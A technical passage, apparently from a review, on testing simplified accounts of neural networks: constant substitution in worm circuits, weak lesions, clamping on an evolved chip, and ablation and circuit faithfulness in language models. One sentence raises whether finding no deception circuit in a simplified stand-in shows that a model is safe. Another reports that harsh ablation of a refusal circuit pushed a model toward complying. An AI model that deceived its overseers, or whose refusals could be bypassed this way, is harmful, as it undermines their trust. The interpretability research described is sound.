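Olivares and colleagues based a systematic test on the distinction between level and signal. They evolved models of a repeating circuit in the nerve cord of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Each circuit had to produce one rhythm for crawling forward and another for crawling backward, with no body attached. The circuit has chemical synapses, which are the weighted connections of the CTRNN equation, and electrical synapses, or gap junctions, which pass current in proportion to the voltage difference between two cells.

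The researchers replaced one connection at a time with a constant input and measured how well the circuit still performed. They tried 1,000 constants for each chemical synapse and 2,000 for each electrical one, and kept the best score separately for forward and backward crawling. If some constant preserved performance, they concluded that the connection only holds the receiving neuron in its working range. If none did, they concluded that the circuit needs the connection's changing signal.

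The two-neuron oscillator from the section on walking controllers needs the signals in all four of its connections, because it stops oscillating if the analyst replaces any of them with a constant. If the analyst replaces the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2, neuron 2 has a constant input and comes to rest, and then neuron 1 does too. The same happens if the analyst replaces the connection in the other direction. Replacing a self-connection leaves only one self-exciting neuron. Every small patch of states in this circuit then shrinks over time, but a repeating cycle would have to enclose a patch whose area stays the same.

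In the best worm circuit, the rhythm comes from a loop of three types of neuron that drive the muscles on the worm's back. AS excites DA, DA excites DB, and DB inhibits AS. The loop has front and rear halves, and either half could oscillate without the other, as long as constants replaced the missing inputs to DA and DB. The neurons that drive the belly muscles, VA, VB and VD, receive the rhythm mainly through an inhibitory connection from AS to VD.

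The 1,000 evolutionary runs produced 110 circuits that met all the criteria. In 108 of them, the same three types of neuron generated the rhythm. The table gives the results for the other connections. An arrow marks a chemical synapse and a dash marks an electrical one.

| Connection | Best circuit | Share of the 108 circuits that needed the signal |
|---|---|---|
| AS → VD | needed the signal | 90% |
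| VD → VB | needed the signal | 100% |
| VD – VA | needed the signal | 64% |
| VD → VA | needed the signal for fine-tuning | 46% |
| DA – VA | needed the signal for fine-tuning | 4% |
| VA → VD | kept 93% of its fitness with a constant | 25% |
| DA → VD | kept 99% of its fitness with a constant | 24% |
| DB → VD | only a minor contribution | 1% |
| VD – VD and VB – VB | lost nothing with a constant | 0% |

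The VD → VB connection was always necessary because VB has no other source of the rhythm. VA can receive the rhythm by two routes, and some circuits used both.

Without the two connections that fine-tune VA, its activity fell almost to zero at its lowest point during backward crawling, where the full circuit kept it high. A constant input can shift this activity, but no constant restored both the size and the shape of the oscillation. The best circuit was unusual in relying on the DA–VA connection to fine-tune VA, so an analyst who had studied only that circuit might have predicted that the connection matters in the worm.

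### A bias towards finding that timing is unnecessary

The search for the best constant favors the conclusion that the circuit does not need the signal. It tries 1,000 or 2,000 constants for each connection, and the connection counts as a source of steady input if just one of them works. That constant may also make the circuit work in a new way. For example, it could push the receiving neuron into a range it never enters in the intact circuit, where it happens to respond well to its other inputs.

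Choosing the constants separately for the two directions adds to this bias. Suppose a connection supplies 1 during forward crawling and 3 during backward crawling, and its target needs a different value for each direction. No single constant could replace the connection, so it must carry a signal about the direction. But when each direction is tested separately, the best constant would be 1 for forward crawling and 3 for backward crawling, and the connection would seem to carry no signal.

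Olivares and colleagues also used a low threshold when they compared the 108 circuits. A circuit passed with a constant if its fitness stayed above 20%. They point out that fitness is the product of eight components, so a circuit at the cutoff still scores above 80% on the average component. If the losses are spread evenly, each component scores 82% (the eighth root of 0.2), but if seven components are perfect, the eighth can fall to 20% before the circuit fails. The figures for the best circuit are easier to interpret because they give the fitness that remained.

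In a noisy simulation, luck would inflate the result further. The highest score among 1,000 equally good constants would be about 3.2 standard deviations above their true average, so an analyst would need to test the best-scoring constant again on fresh trials.

The search makes the opposite conclusion more convincing. If 1,000 constants have failed, the analyst has good reason to think that the connection's changing signal matters. A suitable constant could still lie between two of those tested, but this is unlikely for a neuron like the one in the table of clamped values. Constants spread evenly from −20 to 20, the range allowed for the synaptic weights, would be 0.04 apart, and about 20 of them would preserve that neuron's memory.

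For a stricter test, an analyst can start with the connection's average value in the intact circuit, or require the same constant to work in both directions. Recording the other neurons would also help, because a constant that preserves the score but changes their activity has probably altered the mechanism.

Like single lesions, replacing connections one at a time misses connections that can compensate for each other. Olivares and colleagues checked for this in the best circuit by building a reduced version with only the important connections. With constant inputs to VD and VA, this version reproduced the main features of the rhythm, so the omitted connections were not essential even in combination.

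Electrical synapses need extra care because their effect depends on the receiving neuron as well as the sending one. A gap junction of strength g adds g(yₖ − yᵢ) to the equation of neuron i, where yₖ is the neighbor's voltage, and the −gyᵢ part is an additional leak. If the example neuron, with its self-weight of 6, had a gap junction of strength 1 to a neighbor held at a fixed voltage, its total leak would be 2 per unit of y. Its self-excitation grows by at most 1.5 per unit, so it could have only one resting state. Replacing the whole term with a constant removes the extra leak and can make the neuron bistable, which gives it a memory that the original did not have. The analyst can avoid this by fixing only yₖ and keeping the leak.

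### Lesions weak enough to leave the network working

Even when a neuron is clamped at the right steady level, removing its whole signal can push the network far from its normal operation. Informational lesioning reduces this problem by controlling the strength of the lesion. It treats the lesioned neuron as a noisy channel, which in communication theory is a link that passes on a message with errors. The analyst can vary the noise from large to arbitrarily small.

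Its developers combined it with the functional contribution analysis from the previous section. Earlier work on evolved controllers had found that the contribution values and the accuracy of the predictions depend strongly on how the analyst lesions the neurons. The same neuron can therefore have different contribution values in the same task under different kinds of lesion.

The developers reported three main findings:

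- Weaker lesions led to more accurate predictions.
- Very weak lesions could uncover the long-term effects of a neuron on the network's functioning.
- As the lesions became weaker, the contribution values tended to approach fixed limits, which reflect each neuron's importance in the intact, normally working controller.

A simple version of the method shows why predictions improve. Suppose each lesioned neuron's signal goes missing at random on a fraction ε of time steps, independently of the others, so that ε = 1 is an ordinary lesion and ε = 0 leaves the network intact. If the analyst lesions all the neurons of a 19-neuron network with ε = 0.01, all signals are present on 83% of steps, and more than one is missing on only 1.5%. Because signals are rarely missing together, the total loss is close to the sum of the losses from individual neurons.

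The four-neuron network on which the Performance Prediction Algorithm failed in the previous section is a good test case. Half its score requires A or B, and the other half requires both C and D. If the score on each step depends only on that step's signals, lesioning A or B alone does not change the score, and lesioning C or D alone lowers it by ε/2. Lesioning A and B together lowers it by ε²/2, and lesioning C and D together lowers it by ε − ε²/2.

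| Lesion strength ε | Loss from A and B together | Sum of their single losses | Loss from C and D together | Sum of their single losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.00995 | 0.01 |

With ordinary lesions, adding the single losses gives a badly wrong prediction for both pairs. With weak lesions of ε = 0.01, the error is 0.00005 for each pair. As ε shrinks, the contribution values approach 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which fit this network almost perfectly under weak lesions.

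Weak lesions give A and B no importance, even though each has a Shapley value of 1/4 and removing both halves the score. This is because briefly losing A's signal makes no difference in the intact network while B is there. Weak lesions are therefore useful for measuring how the network normally responds to small faults, but finding backups or deciding which neurons to prune requires strong lesions.

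How long an error lasts also helps explain the finding about long-term effects. Suppose one neuron relays the current sensor reading and another stores a bit for 50 steps, and any missing step erases the bit. With ε = 1, both are useless. With ε = 0.01, the relay fails on 1% of steps, but the memory loses its bit within the 50 steps in about 40% of trials. The weak lesion therefore distinguishes an error that passes at once from one that persists, which the strong lesion can't do.

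The effects of weak lesions are hard to measure. If the agent's score varies from trial to trial by about the same amount at every lesion strength ε, the number of trials needed to measure the effect to a given relative precision grows as 1/ε². Reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 then requires 10,000 times as many trials.

### Showing one sensor the wrong shape

An analyst can also replace a signal with a realistic one from a different situation. In the course paper *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick did this to find out how an agent he had evolved to Beer's specifications tells circles from diamonds.

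Fitzpatrick first established that the agent responds to an object's width, or something closely related to it, rather than to whether the object is round or pointed. The circles had a diameter of 30 and the diamonds had sides of 30, so the diamonds were 42.4 wide from corner to corner. When he enlarged a circle to a width of 42.4, the agent avoided it, and when he shrank a diamond to a width of 30, the agent caught it.

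He then blinded each sensor in turn to find out which ones measure the width. The results were hard to interpret because the agent also uses its sensors to approach the object and stay under it, so blinding one could spoil a catch without affecting the agent's ability to tell the shapes apart.

He solved this by letting one sensor detect the object as if it had the opposite shape, while the other six detected the real one. The altered sensor still responds to an object at the right place and time, and its reading changes only where shape affects it. With this substitution, only two of the seven sensors had much effect on the agent's choice. For an object that starts on the agent's right, these were the rightmost sensor and the one just left of center, and for an object that starts on the left, they were the mirror-image pair, because the network is symmetric.

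Recordings from the two sensors suggested how they work together. The periods in which they detect the object overlap for a diamond but are separated by a gap for a circle. By artificially varying the length of this gap, Fitzpatrick could produce any response from full attraction to full avoidance. He also replaced the sensor readings with two values, high or zero, which removed all information about distance. The agent made the same choices as before and became only slightly less efficient at catching. It therefore needs only the timing of the readings to choose, not their exact values.

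Like single lesions, the substitution can miss sensors that back each other up. The method also requires complete control over the sensors, because no real object would give one sensor the signal from a circle and the other six the signals from a diamond. This control is easy in a simulation.

### Brief kicks to the neurons

Finding where in the network the choice takes place was harder. Every sensor feeds every interneuron, and the interneurons all feed one another, so the activity of all five interneurons was correlated with the object's width. Recordings could not show which of these correlations mattered for the choice.

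Fitzpatrick therefore gave each interneuron a brief kick, a small sudden change to its state, at different times as a diamond fell. Kicks to three of the neurons had little effect at any time. Kicks to the other two, neurons 2 and 5, also had little effect for most of the fall, which lasted about 300 time steps. But between about steps 50 and 100, a kick to either could make the agent catch the diamond as if it were a circle.

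This time window agrees well with a shape-swapping test like Beer's, in which Fitzpatrick's agent responded to the new shape only if the swap came early enough. One experiment disturbed the network and the other its surroundings, so their agreement is good evidence that the agent makes its choice in this period.

It is weaker evidence that neurons 2 and 5 store the choice. A kick has its greatest effect when the network is close to a boundary between two outcomes. In the example neuron, the pulse of strength 1 and length 3 from the section on frozen input leaves the state at 2.46, just short of the boundary at 3. A kick of 0.6 at any time during the pulse switches the neuron on permanently. The same kick a few time units before or after the pulse has no lasting effect, because the neuron's state is then further from the boundary.

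Fitzpatrick also argued against calling the state of the two neurons a representation of the object's shape. The state has this influence only for a short time, which depends on how far away the object is. If the object is on the other side, neurons 1 and 4 have this influence instead. He preferred to describe the event simply as a split between two courses of behavior.

Clark suspected that an agent able to tell the shapes apart would have inner states that code for them. Fitzpatrick found no such state in his main agent, but he mentioned that another agent he evolved had a neuron whose activity was high for diamonds and low for circles. The task therefore allows both kinds of solution, and Fitzpatrick acknowledged that Beer's original agent might work differently from his own.

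### Clamping the cells of an evolved chip

The most ambitious use of clamping was on a physical circuit. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Each cell in the chip's grid can combine signals from its four neighbors by a logical rule. A genotype of 1,800 bits encoded the rules and connections of 100 cells in one corner. Thompson's program loaded each genotype onto the real chip and scored it by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones.

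Like an evolved neural network, this circuit is a recurrent system in continuous time that nobody designed. Each of its cells passes on a signal in less than 5 billionths of a second, while the tones repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second. The circuit had no clock to bridge these timescales. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched its output cleanly between 0 and 5 volts as the tone changed.

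Thompson first traced all the paths that lead to the output and removed every cell and wire that was not on one. About half remained. He then used clamping to find the largest set of cells that he could hold constant at the same time without affecting the circuit's behavior. The search worked as follows:

1. Pick a cell at random and clamp its output to 0 or 1, also at random.
2. Measure the circuit's performance.
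3. If performance has dropped, release the cell. Otherwise, leave it clamped.
4. Repeat with another cell.

Step 1 can try either value, so the search avoids the problem of forcing every cell to zero and can clamp a cell at 1 if that cell only needs to supply a steady 1.

The search had trouble with cells whose individual effects were tiny. Clamping one of them lowered the score by less than the program could detect, so the program left the clamp in place. Once all of them were clamped, the loss was noticeable. Suppose each clamp lowers the score by 0.1% and the program can detect only losses of 0.5% or more. If it compares each score with the previous one, it can accept ten such clamps in a row and lose 1%. Comparing every score with the original circuit's would keep the total loss below the detection limit. Thompson dealt with the difficult cells by hand, watching the output on an oscilloscope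 for several minutes after adding a clamp.

The result of this kind of search can also depend on the order in which the program tests the cells. If two cells back each other up, the program clamps whichever it tries first and then has to keep the other. The final set is one combination of cells that is enough for the task, and there may be others. Thompson ran the automatic search several times to guide his decisions.

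Of the 100 cells, 32 had to remain free. He had already removed some of these from the diagram because no path connected them to the output. Clamping those in the top-left corner had only a small effect, such as unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one at the bottom right severely damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell used its output. Two active connections between other cells passed through it, but the clamp did not cut them.

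Thompson concluded that these cells must influence their neighbors by some means other than the normal wiring. He suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

The rule for deleting disconnected units, given in the section on pruning, therefore holds in a simulated network, where the equations contain every interaction. It can fail in a physical circuit because the wiring diagram shows only the interactions that the designers intended. On this chip, deleting cells by tracing the wires would have removed parts that the circuit needed. Clamping revealed this because it tested the cells on the real hardware.

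The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it evolved. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range of temperatures present during evolution, but made brief errors when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows. When he moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7%, although the wiring was identical. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there.

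## Testing simplified accounts against the original network

Clamping showed that a cell on Thompson's chip was essential, although an analyst who traced the wires would have deleted it. Simulated networks have no such hidden couplings, but two techniques can still lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron because they change the network in different ways. The table compares the techniques and lists which of the three fidelity tests (performance, trajectory and perturbation) analysts usually ran.

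| Technique | What the analyst fixes or changes | What it can show | Typical error | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps or linear segments | The shape of σ | All possible resting states | Adds or removes stable states | Trajectory, for networks fitted to recordings |
| Dynamical modules | Neurons that are not switching | The order of events and rough timing | Mistimes transitions that overlap | Trajectory, and some predicted effects of parameter changes |
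| Frozen input | Sensor readings | Attractors and basins at each moment | Points to states the network has no time to reach | Trajectory |
| Pruning | Deletes units or connections | A size that is enough for the task | The remaining weights readapt and the mechanism changes | Performance |
| Single lesions | One neuron at zero | What the intact network loses | Misses backups | Performance |
| Multiple lesions | Many neurons at zero | Each neuron's share of the score | Reflects heavily damaged networks | Performance |
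| Constant substitution | One signal at a constant | Whether changes in the signal matter | The best constant may make the circuit work in a new way | Performance |
| Swapped signals and kicks | One signal or state, briefly or in part | When and where the agent makes a choice | Mistakes closeness to a boundary for storage | Perturbation |

Performance is the most common test and the easiest to pass. A lesion disturbs the original network, but it counts as a perturbation test only if the analyst first used a simplified account to predict the result. Among the lesion methods, the Performance Prediction Algorithm comes closest to this because it predicts the effects of combinations of lesions that the analyst has not yet tried, although these are still lesions of the same kind.

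### Different conclusions about the same neuron

Suppose a partner neuron sends a signal to the example neuron, which can store one bit as long as the sum of its bias and input is between −3.415 and −2.585. The table shows what happens to this memory when an analyst clamps the partner's output at 0, at its average or at 1. In each row, the bias is one at which the memory works without clamping.

| Partner's normal activity | Clamped at 0 | Clamped at its average | Clamped at 1 |
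|---|---|---|---|
| Always off (weight 2, bias −3) | memory works | memory works | stuck on |
| Always on (weight 2, bias −5) | stuck off | memory works | memory works |
| Varies between 0 and 1 (weight 0.2, bias −3.1) | memory works | memory works | memory works |

The memory works whatever the varying partner does, although that partner would stand out in a recording because the other two never change. The varying partner resembles neuron 9 in the ten-neuron test network, which was active at the right times but had no effect.

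The partner that is always off looks dispensable if the analyst lesions it but essential if the analyst forces it on. Both results are correct, because the memory works only when this partner sends no signal.

The partner that is always on is the one described in the section on clamping, and only its steady level matters. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction in language models by splitting each component's output into a mean and the variation around it.

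A neuron that is inactive in every recorded trial can still be needed under other conditions. For example, unit 6 of controller C2 might be needed in an arena with lower walls.

### Can a false model explain?

Every simplified network is, strictly speaking, a false description of the original. Philosophers of science use the term "idealization" for deliberate distortion of this kind. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg observed that philosophers agreed on the importance of idealization but not on its nature or justification. He distinguished Galilean idealization, which makes a problem tractable, from minimalist idealization, which isolates the factors that matter. A third kind uses several models with different distortions. In *Idealization* (2014), Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argue that each kind has its own justification.

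Replacing σ with a step is a Galilean distortion, which is meant to be temporary, so scientists can check it by removing it. To remove it gradually, let the neuron's output be σ(βx), where x is again its state plus its bias. A very large β gives the step, and β = 1 gives the original neuron. With the bias centered, a neuron with self-weight w can be bistable only if βw is greater than 4. A neuron with w = 6 is still bistable at β = 1, so the step version correctly represented its memory. A neuron with w = 3 stops being bistable once β falls to 4/3, so the memory it had in the step version came from the distortion.

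Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, ask whether such checks are necessary to justify an idealization. They argue that the standard philosophical account of de-idealization is itself too idealized, and they propose a broader one with looser standards for how close the result must come to a more realistic description. Looser standards are attractive because a full reversal is often impossible, but stopping early can mislead. The two-neuron oscillator from the section on switches has four stable states under the step, and it keeps all four when β is lowered to 2, but by β = 1 they are gone and the network oscillates.

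Pruning and lesioning are closer to minimalist idealization. An analyst who reduces a controller to four neurons leaves out the rest with no plan to restore it. The justification is that the missing parts make no difference to the behavior being studied, which the analyst can test by disturbing the original network.

Some philosophers accept explanations from idealized models only if the idealization is "harmless". In *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, Wayne considers this position untenable and argues that models with other idealizations can explain too. He writes about physics, where an explanation often covers a whole class of systems. The stricter view seems safer for evolved controllers, because the analyst usually wants to explain one network. A harmful idealization can remove the behavior that needs explaining, as the step removed the oscillator's rhythm.

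In *Milking a spherical cow*, Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024) defend toy models in neuroscience, a field that has tended to favor models that are grounded in data and can make specific, testable predictions. Beer's circle-catching agent is a toy model because it does not represent any particular animal, but it can show that an agent may sort objects into two categories without a neuron that detects either one.

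A toy model can be useful without matching any animal, but the analysis of it still has to be correct. If an analyst misunderstands how the model works, it no longer supports the general point drawn from it. Analysts also have less excuse for such errors than biologists do, since they can test their accounts against the complete original network.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists rarely know enough about a brain to tell whether their methods give the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried common methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The Atari game console used a nearly identical version. The processor contains 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied. They ran three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) for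 ten simulated seconds each.

In the lesion experiment, a game counted as stopped if the system failed to draw its first frame. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when lesioned, 186 stopped only one, and the remaining 1,565 or so stopped none. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors only implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits.

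Other methods did little better:

- The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five they show was directly involved in setting it.
- A statistical analysis of influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps intermediate results. It missed the influence in the other direction in Pitfall.
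- A method that summarizes the activity of all the transistors in six signals picked out the processor's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. It did not show how the processor uses them.

An earlier parable by Brown, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), makes a similar point. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those without a proper picture have a damaged video card. She learns that the picture depends on the video card, but not how the computer produces the picture.

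Jonas and Kording acknowledge weaknesses in their own comparison, since brains and processors differ in many ways and evolution produces different designs than engineers do. They also note that their simulation covered only the start of each game, with nobody playing. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation.

The type of lesion also matters. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it on, which corresponds to the last column of the table of partner neurons, so a transistor would count as essential even if it only had to be off at some moment. They also lesioned only one transistor at a time and recorded only whether a frame appeared, so the experiment could not reveal backups or partial failures.

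A more basic difference is that a processor keeps its program separate from its hardware. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's memory, and the same transistors run every game. An evolved controller has no separate program. Its weights determine its behavior, so a neuron can specialize in one behavior, as the command neuron did in the foraging agents. The evidence for that neuron was also much stronger than a list of harmful lesions, because the researchers had clamped it both on and off.

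The microprocessor study is therefore strong evidence against inferring what a part does from the behavior that stops when it is damaged. It is weaker evidence against using lesions to test a specific hypothesis, which is how Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single lesions.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Researchers can measure how much a simplification distorts a large trained network by running the original and simplified versions on the same thousands of inputs. Much of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence of symbols. Its attention heads determine which positions in the sequence to take information from by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, called the query, with a similar list for each available position, called the key.

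Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. They tested whether the models could choose the right closing bracket when the opening one was at least ten positions earlier. They then simplified the second layer by keeping only the main directions in which its keys and queries varied.

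With four directions left, the simplified model matched nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The main directions seemed to capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and to miss finer distinctions that the original needed for harder cases.

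A later experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the same effect in a simpler network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

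Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that resembles the step function. The simplified model gave all its attention to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several. It matched the original in every test except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%. An analyst who relied on it would have overestimated the original's abilities, whereas the first simplification led to underestimates.

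The pattern was less uniform in larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. When the researchers simplified one attention head at a time, agreement with the original model was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it was no lower on Java code with deeper nesting. Simplifying one head, which seemed to copy words from earlier in the code, had an especially large effect. For repeated words, it reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

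More recent results support the general finding. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested two methods that describe a language model's activity as a combination of learned features. In both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, the descriptions became less faithful as new text differed more from the text used to build them. Changing the time period reduced faithfulness less than changing the subject area or using deliberately misleading text.

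A simplified model can also match the original's output while computing it differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a popular kind of replacement model on a small logical network whose true circuit was known. The replacement could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts with the same output. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the proxy fidelity problem and asks whether researchers who find no circuit for deception in a simplified stand-in may conclude that the original model is safe.

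### What to put in place of a removed part

Whether a component's output is replaced with zero, its average or some other value also has a large effect in language models. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways the replacement can do harm: deletion, which removes information the rest of the network needs, and spoofing, which inserts false information, so that the network responds as if it had received a different input or behaves in a way it never did in training.

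To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that harms performance least. They compared it with other replacements in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 33.0% of the loss with the average, and 17.7% of the loss with resampling, which uses the component's value on a randomly chosen other input.

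The argument is that no constant carries any information about the current sentence, so if one constant does less harm than another, the difference must be due to spoofing. By this reasoning, nearly nine-tenths of the typical damage from zeroing does not come from losing the component's information.

That reasoning is sound, but the objection from the worm circuit still applies to the best constant, because a search could find a value that makes the network work in a new way. Li and Janson ask how well the model could do without the component, which is a slightly different question from what the component does in normal operation.

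The replacement value also affects how researchers judge a circuit, a small set of components that is supposed to perform a task by itself. Other researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand for the same sentences. This circuit looks close to optimal when the best constants replace everything outside it, because an automated search could reduce its loss by only 29% without making it larger. It looks poor with the other replacement values, for which smaller circuits had 84–85% lower loss.

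Several 2026 studies found the same sensitivity:

- In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for completing a program's documentation scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third when the researchers set everything else to its average. The researchers had built the circuits using a different replacement.
- In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the type of input used to find them. This advantage was significant in every model under resampling, but it disappeared under zeroing and averaging.
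- *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit for refusing requests. It recovered 85% of the gap between refusing and complying under a mild replacement, but a harsher one pushed the model towards complying.

A better replacement value does not solve the problem of backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared ways of finding backup heads in GPT-2 Small, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four kinds of replacement value, lesioning heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, while a method that lesions heads in combination scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

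Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They use pairs of statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. Let m be the midpoint of a neuron's activity on the two statements, and let Δ be its activity on the other statement minus its activity on the current one. Replacing the neuron's activity with v then gives a dose of

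λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged, 0 removes the difference in its activity between the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. If a neuron's activity is 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one. Zeroing the neuron therefore inserts an exaggerated signal for "false" in both cases instead of removing the signal.

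Ahmad and colleagues used this scale to study self-repair, in which other components seem to compensate for a lesion. In four language models, they varied the dose to the one or two neurons that mattered most for judging truth. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably and almost linearly. Most of the 68 already oppose the main signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes their opposition, which can make them look as if they had started to help.

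Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses well, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation. This is a mild perturbation test, because the new doses lay between the old ones. The result agrees with work on informational lesioning in evolved controllers, where varying a lesion's strength also revealed effects that did not show up under full lesions.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

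A different approach is to train a network that is easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance with all other units held at their average values. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The one for closing strings had 12 units and nine connections.

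Gao and colleagues also removed the circuits and left the rest of the network intact, which severely harmed performance. These are separate requirements. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the first faithfulness and defines it as

(score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

If the full model scores 0.9, the circuit 0.86 and the fully ablated network 0.5, faithfulness is 0.9. A circuit can score well on this measure without being necessary. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 14 of 16 circuits with 20 neurons each had a faithfulness of at least 0.95. Removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 of the 16 cases, which suggests that some predictions did not depend on the circuit alone.

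The best evidence for one of the OpenAI circuits came from a perturbation test. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it add one too many. Both errors occurred in the full model, and the dilution also affected ordinary models of similar ability.

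They also tried replacing the units' graded activity with two fixed values, much like the step function. This often worked, but the results varied a lot. Some units had three meaningful values (for text outside a list, inside one list, and inside a list within a list), so an on/off version would merge two of them.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. Their test replaces each supposedly irrelevant unit's value with its average. They found it much harder to pass a stricter test, which allows the replacement to be any value the unit takes on ordinary text.

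*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on three tasks in simple English. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, and results on the third were mixed. But the pruning method could also find circuits for behavior there was no reason to expect from the model. It found a circuit of about 30 units that was over 95% accurate at following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten units.

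Some units also changed roles. One responded to male names in the original model but to female names in the pruned one. In another test, a sentence mentioned two people, and the model had to choose the pronoun for the first. Drori pruned the model using only sentences about two people of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by following the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the reversal. Many of the pruned circuits scored close to zero on these same-gender sentences.

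Drori mostly set removed units to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. The results therefore do not show that the OpenAI circuits are wrong, and the bracket circuit has independent support. A researcher commenting on the study suggested why small size and good performance were still not enough to validate a circuit, as the results showed. A search over many units can find removals whose harmful effects happen to cancel out. The suggested remedy is to remove random or deliberately unfavorable subsets of the supposedly irrelevant units.

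Pruning an ordinary network after training seems to help analysis less than training a network to be sparse. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning an image-recognition transformer slightly enlarged its circuits at the same fidelity, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights have an understandable function in models trained to be sparse, which is not true of ordinary models.

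### What is different about a small controller

Evolved controllers share the problems of replacement values, backups and unfamiliar conditions, but the number of possible circuits to search is much less of a problem for them. A network of 19 neurons has 524,288 subsets, while there are about 4 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 units from 10,000. In a small controller, the analyst may be able to test every combination of lesions, or at least every combination of a few, instead of relying on a search.

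An evolved agent's fitness is usually one number for a whole trial. Two controllers with the same score may have moved their agents quite differently, so the analyst needs to compare the agents' paths as well. By contrast, researchers can compare two language models in detail on a single input, because each model gives a probability for every possible next word.

The largest difference is that an agent's movements affect what it senses next. In most of the language experiments above, the text stays the same whatever the researchers do to the model. In an agent, a small error can grow. The example neuron changes its own input at a rate of 0.1(½ − o), where o is its output. Its output averages exactly one half over a full cycle. If the analyst clamps the output that drives the movement at one half, the input stops changing, but if they use 0.6 by mistake, the input falls by 0.01 per time unit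 and is 3 lower after 300 units.

A language model writing a long text also takes its own output as input, so errors could build up there too. Researchers can avoid this feedback loop by testing the model one word at a time. The closest equivalent for an agent is to record the intact agent's sensor readings and replay them to the altered network. If the network gives the right motor commands during the replay but fails when it controls the body, small errors are probably growing through the feedback loop.

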